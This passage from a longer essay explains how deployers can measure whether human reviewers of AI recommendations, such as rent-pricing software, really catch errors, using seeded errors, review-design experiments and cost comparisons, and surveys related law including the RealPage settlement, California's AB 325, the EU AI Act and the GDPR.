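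Airport security has long used the same counts. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts a screener's decisions into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. These categories come from signal detection theory, which measures a person's skill separately from her caution. If the careful manager became more suspicious without getting better at telling good rents from wrong ones, the theory's standard model predicts that she could stop 40 wrong rents instead of 30, but would refuse about 68 good ones instead of 19. If each wrong rent costs $500 and each good rent refused costs $200, the ten extra catches save $5,000 and the 49 extra mistakes cost $9,800. An employer that rewards only the detection rate may therefore make its reviewers more suspicious and get worse results.

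### How to run the test

Before testing reviewers, the deployer has to decide what counts as a wrong recommendation. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study with eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with statistics students. Nobody had settled how the assistant should behave, and one tutor realised they had criticised it in one chat for the opposite of what seemed wrong in another. Without an agreed standard, it is impossible to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. The researchers argue that a better screen can't supply that standard, and that the teaching team, the deployer or the provider has to choose one and take responsibility for it.

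For rents, two experienced managers could each price a flat from the full file without seeing the recommended rent. The recommendation counts as wrong if their prices are both more than 5% above it or both more than 5% below it. If the managers disagree with each other, the case is unsuitable for the test.

The next step is to create seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong and placed among the real ones. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then introducing exactly one known error. The deployer could take a rent that both experts consider right, change one fact in a copy of the file, such as listing a studio as a one-bedroom flat, and run the software again. This would produce a wrong rent that looks like any other.

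A seeded rent must never reach a tenant. If the manager accepts it, the system should block it, tell her it was a test and restore the verified rent. A hospital that can't risk even a short delay can instead use old cases in a test copy of the software.

The seeded errors should resemble mistakes the system really makes. Lijo, who tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs, planted five kinds, including a figure from an old period, another company's figure and a pair of swapped digits. The test also logged every figure the reviewer looked up, so how much a reviewer checks can be measured separately from how much she finds. Partway through, it turned out that an invisible character in three company names was making lookups fail, so it is worth doing a small trial run first.

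Some seeded errors should be omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the seeded errors, at similar rates for omissions and factual mistakes. A property firm can test for omissions by removing an underpriced flat from the morning's list and seeing whether the manager notices.

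To measure false refusals, the deployer also needs recommendations that the experts have confirmed as correct. It can draw these at random from the ordinary list and count how many the managers refuse.

The results should then be split by kind of error and by time in the session, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the requests piled up. To help explain a poor score, *Known Good, Known Bad* has reviewers work once under neutral instructions and once after being explicitly asked to look for errors. If managers catch 14% of seeded errors under neutral instructions and 70% after a warning, they have the skill and the information but aren't looking, probably because of the workload, the effort of refusing or the targets. If they catch only 20% even after a warning, easing those pressures won't help much, and they need better evidence or training.

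The screen can also hide the recommendation for some randomly chosen flats until the manager has entered her own rent. Suppose that, for flats with a seeded error, her own figure is close to the verified rent 60% of the time, but her final figure is close only 20% of the time when she sees the recommendation first. Seeing the recommendation first is then making her less accurate on those flats. The deployer should make the same comparison for flats with good recommendations, where seeing the recommendation first probably helps her.

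### Confident reviewers who miss errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows why asking reviewers how well they check is a poor substitute for testing them. In the study, 36 people each did six small programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

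The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a result, or 39%. When they missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 for the faults they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed.

Activity logs would also have misled an auditor. People who resolved a fault spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They also took longer (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but fixing a fault takes time, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more faults.

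Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The choice of fault mattered even more, with success rates ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Whoever picks the seeded errors can therefore largely determine the score. A deployer comparing two screens should use errors of the same kinds and difficulty for both, and a buyer who hears a vendor's detection rate should ask to see the errors used in the test.

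Alertness may fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and across the whole study participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. They improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Feedback, practice or both may explain the improvement.

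### How many seeded errors are enough

If managers catch 14 of 100 seeded errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. That is enough to show that they don't catch most errors, but a test of this size can't reliably detect a small improvement. If they caught 22 of another 100 after a redesign, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Results for one person are much less certain. A manager who catches three of 20 seeded errors could plausibly have a true catch rate from 5% to 36%, so the employer shouldn't discipline her for scoring below a colleague who caught five. These ranges are valid only if the results are independent. If two managers reviewed most of the seeded errors, the total is weak evidence of how well the rest of the team catches them.

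With one seeded error in every 50 recommendations, the team has to review 5,000 recommendations to collect 100 results. Ten managers who each review forty rents a day would need about two and a half weeks. If 5% of real recommendations are wrong, the seeding raises the share of wrong rents to about 7%, which is close enough to normal conditions.

### What airports learned from false threats

Airports have run a test like this for decades. Real bombs and guns are so rare that screeners could work for years without seeing one. Threat image projection adds an old X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum score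 has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the false threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they found about a third unrealistic. In some, the weapon lay at an odd angle, seemed to pass through a shoe, or was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Of the images in which the threat lay among loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those in which it was inside a bag. The researchers conclude that the score probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. The score is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who score higher also do better in certification tests.

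Undercover tests at US airports had much worse results. Good Morning America cites an ABC News report that, in Department of Homeland Security tests, screening failed 95% of the time to stop inspectors carrying weapons or explosive materials. This figure isn't comparable with the 88%, because it comes from another country and covers the whole checkpoint, including passenger screening. But it shows how risky it would be to treat a score on planted images as the share of real attacks that security would stop.

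Undercover tests can also make reviewers look better than they are. In June 2016 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, told a Senate committee about tests in which local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. The TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners at most of them did worse. Officials acknowledged that the first results seemed to confirm their suspicion that the local tests had not stayed secret. A deployer should therefore choose testers from outside the reviewers' management, and certainly not from the vendor.

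GAO also found gaps in the data from false threat images. New X-ray machines weren't compatible with the software, so some airports had switched the images off for long periods. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. An update to pricing software could similarly disable a test, so someone should check each month that the seeded errors still appear.

The TSA later analysed several months of results and concluded, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, that the images kept screeners alert. But because the software inserts the images at random, the TSA found that they provided too little information to help design training. An employer therefore has a reason to choose and label its seeded errors by type.

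Images with known answers can keep people alert because seeing more targets changes how they judge. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people classified blood cells on a medical labelling platform. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. Among the rest, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells in the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

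An employer can therefore use frequent seeded errors and quick feedback to make reviewers more vigilant in their real work. But reviewers will also reject more good recommendations, and the higher detection rate may last only while the seeding continues. An employer that wants to measure ordinary performance should keep seeded errors rare.

### Let reviewers judge before they see the advice

Once the test has given a baseline, the deployer can try a different design and test again. The best-known proposal is to make people commit to an answer before the AI shows its own. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance, and found that they reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions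 for Execution Plans* (2026) notes in its review of that work.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. All three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The method may work for some tasks and people, so a vendor that advertises it should show results for reviewers like the buyer's.

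It also takes time. If pricing a flat takes the manager three minutes, pricing all forty before she sees any recommendation takes two hours, and the software no longer saves her much work. She could instead do this for four flats chosen at random, which takes 12 minutes. This lets the employer keep measuring how far the software sways her, but it protects only those four decisions unless the habit carries over to the others.

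An easier variation is to show a range. If the screen suggests $2,250 to $2,400 instead of $2,325, the manager has to choose a figure rather than just click to accept one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes both ideas in a list of ways to make oversight real. It also mentions research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. The effect of a redesign can fade in the same way, so the employer should repeat the test after several months.

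### Show the evidence without a recommendation

The software could also show the manager recent leases, vacancies and enquiries, and let her set the rent. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared designs of this kind in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present among them. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Two other groups got a recommendation with additional information.

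Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was present. Adding an explanation lowered their threshold further. Those who saw only evidence had about the same threshold as people with no AI. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because a test of accuracy alone would miss it. In a criminal investigation, a lower threshold could mean more false accusations. But the shift isn't always harmful. Participants without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations moved those who received them towards a more neutral threshold. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm, which is another reason to report detection and false refusals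 separately.

The evidence-only design was slower, taking 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. At that ratio, a morning's review that takes the manager half an hour would take about 50 minutes. On this evidence, her accuracy would not improve, though the evidence comes from word puzzles, which are very different from rent decisions. The design makes most sense for infrequent, serious decisions, especially when the review's sole purpose is to get an independent opinion.

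### Send reviewers fewer and better-chosen cases

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

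Choosing cases well can greatly increase the number of errors a reviewer catches. Suppose two of the manager's forty daily rents are wrong, and she has time to check ten properly and catches 80% of the errors among them. If the ten are chosen at random, they contain half an error on average, and she catches 0.4 errors a day. If the software puts the riskiest rents first and those ten contain one of the two errors, she catches an average of 0.8 a day in the same half hour.

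How much of a system's work people need to review depends on how well the system can pick out its own doubtful cases, which its accuracy doesn't reveal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. A buyer choosing between two products should ask how much review each needs to reach the same reliability, as well as how accurate each is.

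The manager should still get one or two cases a day, picked at random from those the software rates as safe. Otherwise, nobody will find out when the software starts getting those cases wrong.

In the ninth week of their study, Faas and colleagues added six features to the tutors' screen, including a filter for choosing which chats to review. Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter because it let them concentrate on more interesting chats and made a repetitive job more bearable. They also liked a page for sharing odd cases with one another. But the chats that interest a reviewer aren't necessarily the ones most likely to contain errors, so an employer that offers a filter should also assign some cases.

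The new features did less to convince the tutors that their work mattered. The researchers used the tutors' comments to change the assistant's instructions once, but the tutors wanted to see such effects continuously. Before the changes, one tutor didn't know whether the comments helped. That doubt is damaging because it lowers what a reviewer expects to gain by checking, one of the terms in the earlier inequality. The study covered eight people who used the new screen for only about three weeks, and it measured their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. It offers useful ideas for keeping reviewers engaged, but no evidence that more engaged reviewers stop more mistakes.

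Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers rotate reviewers to protect their attention and train them to recognise fatigue. Both proposals are sensible and easy to test, for example by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch in half-hour and two-hour shifts.

A screen that requires equal effort to accept or refuse a recommendation is also worth testing, because extra work deterred both good and bad refusals in the emissions experiment. An employer can seed errors into the recommendations and compare managers who use this screen with managers who use the old one. If the new screen raises the share of errors caught from 20% to 35% and the share of correct recommendations refused from 2% to 3%, it will probably be worthwhile. If it mostly raises mistaken refusals, the extra work was useful because it prevented some of them.

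### Take a second look at acceptances

A second person can also check a random sample of accepted recommendations. This finds kinds of error that nobody thought to seed, and it shows how many mistakes reach tenants. But it is a slow way to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. About 5% of the rents that the careless manager accepted are wrong, compared with about 2% for the careful one. In a sample of 100 from each, the second person would expect to find five errors and two, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the managers apart reliably would take a sample of more than 600 from each. About 15 seeded errors each would be enough, because the careless manager catches 5% of errors and the careful one catches 60%.

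The second person should price the flat before learning what the manager decided, or she may simply go along with it. Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem if they all tend to miss the same errors, because the majority will miss them too. In data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only one cell in ten was cancerous. A majority vote among seven of them missed even more.

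### When people make the results worse

All these designs assume that human intervention can improve the decision, but sometimes it makes the decision worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich. The students used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They received estimates from a statistical model or from other people, which some students could adjust and others had to accept unchanged.

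The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were also less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large, and their adjustments to such estimates tended to be smaller, which is a problem for anyone relying on people to catch serious errors. However, being able to adjust the estimates increased students' willingness to use an algorithm by 7 percentage points. A vendor could therefore have a commercial reason to offer an override even if using it makes the results worse.

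However, the students had no special expertise and knew far less about the cases than a property manager knows about her building. They probably could not have recognised a large error from a short profile. The experiment is good evidence against adding a person with no extra information to a reasonably accurate model, but much weaker evidence against review by someone who knows the case.

Evidence from real businesses is mixed, in a way that fits this. The car-parts merchants' overrides helped only with products whose sales were growing, and the estimates for the nine hotels favoured letting the software set prices. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, and attributes this to people following bad advice. That can't fully explain the result, because someone who followed every recommendation would match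 the AI's performance. People must also have changed right answers or made wrong ones worse.

The objection is correct that human review must be shown to help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts human intervention as a source of risk that good oversight should reduce. But poor results with one review screen don't show that people can't help. If managers refuse good rents and miss bad ones when they have 20 seconds for each, the employer has learned only how well they review in 20 seconds.

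### Better review, an automated check or none

The measured rates make it possible to compare the options. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the detection rate, f the false refusal rate, L the loss from a wrong recommendation to everyone it affects, c the loss from refusing a good one, and k the cost of reviewing one recommendation. Compared with adopting everything, a review gains on average

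**p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × c − k**

for each recommendation. For the careful manager, with L = $500, c = $200 and k = $6, this is $15 − $3.80 − $6 = $5.20. For the careless one it is about −$8, even if her time costs nothing.

The table adds an automated check that flags half of the wrong rents and 5% of the good ones, and costs $100 per 1,000 rents. In the last row, a manager reviews only the flagged rents, so she has time to look at them properly and releases most of the good ones.

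| Option, for 1,000 rents | Wrong rents stopped | Good rents refused | Cost of checking | Gain over adopting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Careless review | 2 or 3 | 46 or 47 | $0 | About −$8,100 |
| Careful review of every rent | 30 | 19 | $6,000 | $5,200 |
| Automated check blocks what it flags | 25 | 48 | $100 | $2,800 |
| Manager reviews what the check flags | 22 | 5 | $538 | About $9,500 |

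These figures are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If only five rents in 1,000 were wrong, careful review of everything would lose about $8,500, and would be worthwhile only if each wrong rent cost more than about $3,300. A missed cancer does far more harm than that, so a hospital can justify a lot of checking for rare errors, while a leasing office can't.

A simulation of US food assistance payments suggests that people should also review some cases the automated check didn't flag. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), when the AI caught 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by also doing ordinary reviews of other cases. Even when the AI caught all detectable errors, the numbers were 21 and 27. The simulation sets reviewers' success rate in advance, so it doesn't account for the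 possibility that they check less carefully when a case has no flag.

Automated checks can miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI models checking clinical notes were particularly bad at noticing what a note had left out, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tried made them good enough to use on single notes. If the vendor supplies both the recommendation and the check, both may also rely on the same faulty data. The deployer should test the automated check with the same seeded errors it gives its reviewers.

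A reasonable rule is for the deployer to keep the current review if its gain is positive and look for cheaper ways to get the same detection rate. If the gain is negative, the deployer should test reviewers with enough time, good evidence and a warning that errors are present. If they then do well, it should redesign the review to bring everyday working conditions closer to those of the test, starting by giving reviewers fewer cases. If they still do badly, an automated check is the better choice for errors that a computer can verify, such as a studio recorded as a one-bedroom flat. People should continue to review the cases that depend on knowledge the system lacks.

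If none of these options produces a gain, the deployer can let the software decide. Someone should still check a random sample every month, because p can change with the vendor's next update.

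## Write the reviewer's freedom to refuse into contracts and law

A deployer can redesign its review only as far as the vendor's software allows. If the vendor controls the defaults, the steps for refusing a recommendation and the log, the deployer has to get control of them through its contract, unless a court or legislature imposes rules on the vendor. The most detailed rules of this kind come from the US government's antitrust settlement with RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents.

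### The RealPage judgment

Part V of the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which RealPage accepted that November, regulates how landlords approve and refuse recommended rents. Most of the judgment restricts the company's use of competing landlords' private data.

Under paragraph V.A.1, RealPage may offer auto-accept only if it requires users to set the limits themselves, including the largest increase and decrease, so it can't keep its old defaults of 3% a day and 8% a week. The judgment doesn't forbid a landlord from entering 50%, though, which would leave almost no human review. RealPage's advisors may also still discuss settings with individual clients, as long as they use only public data and the client's own data.

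Paragraph V.A.5 goes further and bars RealPage from offering a product that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject or override a recommendation. On a natural reading, RealPage may not require managers to comment on a refusal, restrict the reasons they can give, or automatically escalate the refusal to their boss. It is less clear whether a product may let managers accept forty rents with one button but make them refuse rents one at a time, since RealPage could argue that it has only made accepting convenient. An auditor could time accepting and refusing, but the judgment sets no limit on how many more clicks or seconds refusing may take.

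The same paragraph makes an exception that lets landlords use RealPage's software to record their decisions to reject or override recommendations. An owner may reasonably want to know why a manager keeps cutting rents. But a landlord could use the exception to require a reason for every refusal and not for acceptances, which would restore much of the friction the government complained about.

Paragraph V.C forbids RealPage from requiring or rewarding acceptance of its recommendations, and from giving its staff incentives to "solicit, request, or get" acceptance. This ban took effect as soon as the court entered a preliminary order, but RealPage had 180 days to change its software. Part V doesn't cover how landlords treat their own employees, so a landlord may still tell its managers to accept 95% of recommendations and pay them a bonus for doing so.

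The judgment also addresses recommendations that could rise more easily than they could fall. Any percentage limit on how far a recommendation moves from the previous day's must be the same in both directions, and the user chooses it. Under paragraph V.B, users must also be able to let recommendations go as far below the market range as they go above it. The software allegedly never recommended a rent below that range. It now can, but only if the landlord has set it to do so, and paragraph V.B does not require RealPage to make that setting the default.

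These rules protect competition between landlords, which depends on each landlord deciding for itself, whether or not it decides well. Hospitals have a different aim, and a general ban on impeding overrides would have outlawed the Philadelphia hospitals' blood thinner warning. Lawmakers who borrow paragraph V.A.5 for other fields should allow friction that someone has tested and can justify.

### What the critics said

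The government had to invite public comments before a judge could approve the deal, and it received eight. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger competition, doubted that freedom to refuse would be enough. It imagined RealPage recommending an arbitrary 20% rent increase to every client in a local market. Each landlord rejects that as too much but still raises its rents by 10%, because it expects its competitors to have received similar advice.

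Say the software recommends raising the rent on a flat from $2,000 to $2,400, and the landlord charges $2,200. RealPage's definition counts this as a refusal because the rent is 8.3% below the recommendation. If every landlord does the same, the acceptance rate is zero even though rents rise by 10%. The measure suggested earlier for rent decisions, the share of the recommended change that landlords adopted, is 50%.

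The example assumes that landlords trust one another not to undercut them, but a landlord with many empty flats would be tempted to do so. The institute's point about measurement holds even if rents rise by less. A right to refuse protects a manager from being made to charge $2,400, but that figure can still influence the rent she chooses instead, and the judgment has no rule about the gap between the two. The American Antitrust Institute asked the government to keep watching rents in the affected markets and to reopen the case if they stayed too high.

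The institute also objected that landlords could still type competitors' private data into the software, which could use it to recommend rents. It believed that RealPage could train its models on that data too, but this seems to be mistaken, since paragraph IV.A.3 forbids it.

The government told the court that the RealPage settlement fully resolved its concerns, Perlman reported on May 1 in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). The Department of Justice said in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026) that it had considered the comments carefully and stood by the judgment. A federal judge in North Carolina then approved the settlement, Dixon reported on May 19 in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

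The judgment lasts seven years, or four if the government decides it no longer needs to supervise RealPage, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can add up to 18 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage had to follow the terms before the judge approved them.

RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman told Newsday there had been "a great deal of misinformation" about the software, and that its past use of private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The settlement covers only the federal government's claims. The North Carolina attorney general's office told WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal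 deal had made their claims moot.

A later settlement restricts a buyer, the property manager Willow Bridge. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, would bar Willow Bridge from using another company's pricing software that requires it to accept recommended rents or offers financial rewards for accepting them. The vendor would have to certify that its product complied, though RealPage's products, which are subject to their own judgment, are exempt. This would give vendors that were never sued a commercial reason to drop such terms, because they would otherwise lose a customer. But this settlement too would leave Willow Bridge free to set acceptance targets for its own staff.

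### California bans coercion

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to every vendor and user of a "common pricing algorithm" in the state. The term covers any method that two or more businesses use and that uses competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law makes no exception for public data, so it can cover software even if the vendor has stopped using private lease data.

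AB 325 bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which antitrust law already prohibited. It also bans anyone who uses or distributes the algorithm from coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends. This second ban is newer and more relevant to human review, and it doesn't require proof that competitors agreed with one another.

The law doesn't define coercion, so courts will have to decide how much pressure counts. A vendor would probably break the law by threatening to cancel a landlord's licence unless the landlord accepted 80% of recommendations, but probably not by asking for four minutes of writing per refusal. RealPage's alleged practice of taking disagreements to the manager's boss falls between the two, and a court might also ask whether the landlord had wanted that arrangement. The word "impede" in the RealPage judgment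 covers much milder pressure than "coerce", but the judgment applies to only one company for a few years.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a lawsuit under California's antitrust law. A plaintiff must plausibly allege an unlawful agreement, but doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. This makes it harder for a vendor to get a case dismissed early just by pointing out that customers could override its recommendations.

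### What vendors must build under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the review itself, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. They don't include software that sets ordinary rents.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in oversight measures where that is technically feasible, and identify others for the deployer to carry out. The system must reach the deployer in a form that allows reviewers to:

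- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when it makes recommendations for people to act on
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The article puts part of the responsibility on whoever designs the screen, which many older oversight rules failed to do. But it guarantees only that the reviewer can override the system. It doesn't require overriding to be as easy as accepting, or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A vendor could put a warning about automation bias above a pre-selected "accept" button and claim to have covered the second and fourth points. A regulator could answer that nobody can oversee such a system "effectively", as the article's opening sentence requires. The best evidence for either side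 would be a test of how many seeded errors reviewers catch.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act otherwise leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so it doesn't limit how many cases a reviewer must handle in an hour.

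These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A buyer signing a three-year contract now should ask for the Article 14 features in it, because the duties will probably start before the contract ends.

### When human involvement doesn't count

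Whether a human sign-off is real already matters under the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Even when an exception applies, such as explicit consent, a person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. A company that wants to avoid these duties therefore has a reason to put an employee's name on each decision.

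Europe's data-protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court used similar reasoning against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber hadn't explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge.

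That puts the burden of proof on the company that employs the reviewer, which has the logs, workload figures and training records. An outsider can rarely prove that a reviewer looked at nothing, as Cigna's patients found.

Article 22 can also apply to a vendor when its customer makes the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to people with low scores.

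Suppose a landlord buys a score that predicts whether applicants will pay their rent, and rejects 98 of every 100 applicants whose score is low. After SCHUFA, the vendor can't simply point out that a leasing agent signed each rejection. But how often an agent follows the score doesn't show whether the agent did any checking. An auditor needs to know both how much the score determines the outcome, which matters under the ruling, and what the reviewer did, which matters under the guidelines.

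The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has examined why sign-offs so often fail. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions, including that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system, and that reviewers have the authority to disagree.

Its example from Poland shows that reviewers can have a formal right to override an algorithm but be almost unable to use it. From 2014 to 2019, the country's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. The rules let advisers change the result, but advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

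The Supervisor recommends that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding for itself and apply effective oversight. This recommendation isn't a legal interpretation. The presumption would also cover reviewers who agree with a good system after checking it properly, but it only requires better oversight, so applying it to them by mistake would do fairly little harm.

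### Can oversight rules do harm?

Green, whose survey of 41 oversight policies appeared at the start, believes that rules requiring human oversight can be worse than having no rules. He argues that most people can't do what the rules expect of them, so the rules don't prevent much harm, but they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. An agency that might otherwise have had to defend the algorithm can point to the official who signs the decisions, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

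Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

Crootof and colleagues share much of his diagnosis but put more faith in better rules. They want lawmakers to state the human reviewer's role, then regulate the person and the machine as one system so that the reviewer can fulfill it. For example, a reviewer who is meant to catch errors needs time and evidence, while one who hears appeals needs the power to change the outcome. Hearing appeals can be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve average accuracy, because it lets someone who has lost a benefit explain her case to an official.

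A defender of oversight can also object that Green's test holds algorithms to a higher standard than the officials they would replace, who rarely have to prove that they catch their own mistakes. An agency might keep a slow and biased manual process because it can't yet show that reviewers would catch the errors of an algorithm that would do better. This is a real drawback, so the algorithm with its reviewers should always be compared with the existing process.

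Still, the evidence Green asks for isn't especially expensive. An agency about to automate thousands of benefits decisions can spend a few weeks testing the review with seeded errors, and if it won't, it has no good grounds for calling the review a safeguard. A small landlord with thirty flats would wait years for enough results, so the test is harder to justify. For buyers like that, a regulator or trade body could test the product once and publish the findings.

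### Terms a buyer can ask for

A contract can specify details that the law leaves vague. These five terms would give a deployer the powers it needs to carry out the checks described so far.

| Term | What the contract should provide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Control of defaults | Nothing takes effect without a person's decision unless the buyer has switched that on and entered the limits. Updates don't change the buyer's settings. | Paragraph V.A.1 of the RealPage judgment; the hospital where one default moved a test from 7% of patients to 59.4% |
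| Equal effort | Refusing takes no more steps, reasons or approvals than accepting, apart from entering another figure. The buyer may add friction for cases it names. | Paragraph V.A.5; the nine hotels where copying a recommendation took one click |
| Access to logs | The buyer can export every recommendation, the earlier value, the final value, the time, who decided and whether the software acted alone. | Article 26 of the AI Act; the American Antitrust Institute's point about refused recommendations |
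| Right to seed errors | The buyer may plant errors in a test copy and in live lists, without telling the vendor which they are, and may share the results. | The 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command; the airport tests that hadn't stayed secret |
| No pay for acceptance | The vendor's fee, its staff's bonuses and any payments from third parties don't depend on how many recommendations people accept. | Paragraph V.C; Practice Fusion's opioid alert |

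The second term needs careful wording, because a vendor can comply with "The user may override any recommendation at any time" by providing a form that takes four minutes to fill in. The buyer could instead set a limit, for example that the median refusal may take at most 30 seconds longer than the median acceptance, and measure it in a test copy before paying the final instalment.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a landlord that signs one-year leases. If the manager accepts a bad rent recommendation in January, the landlord may find out only when the tenant leaves the following January, and by then it could have deleted the log. Keeping logs for three years would cover the lease and a dispute about it.

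The last term rules out fees based on savings, which some buyers like because they pay nothing when the product saves them nothing. A buyer who wants the vendor to share the risk can tie part of the fee to results instead, such as revenue compared with similar buildings that don't use the software. The vendor then earns more when a manager corrects a bad recommendation, as well as when she accepts a good one.

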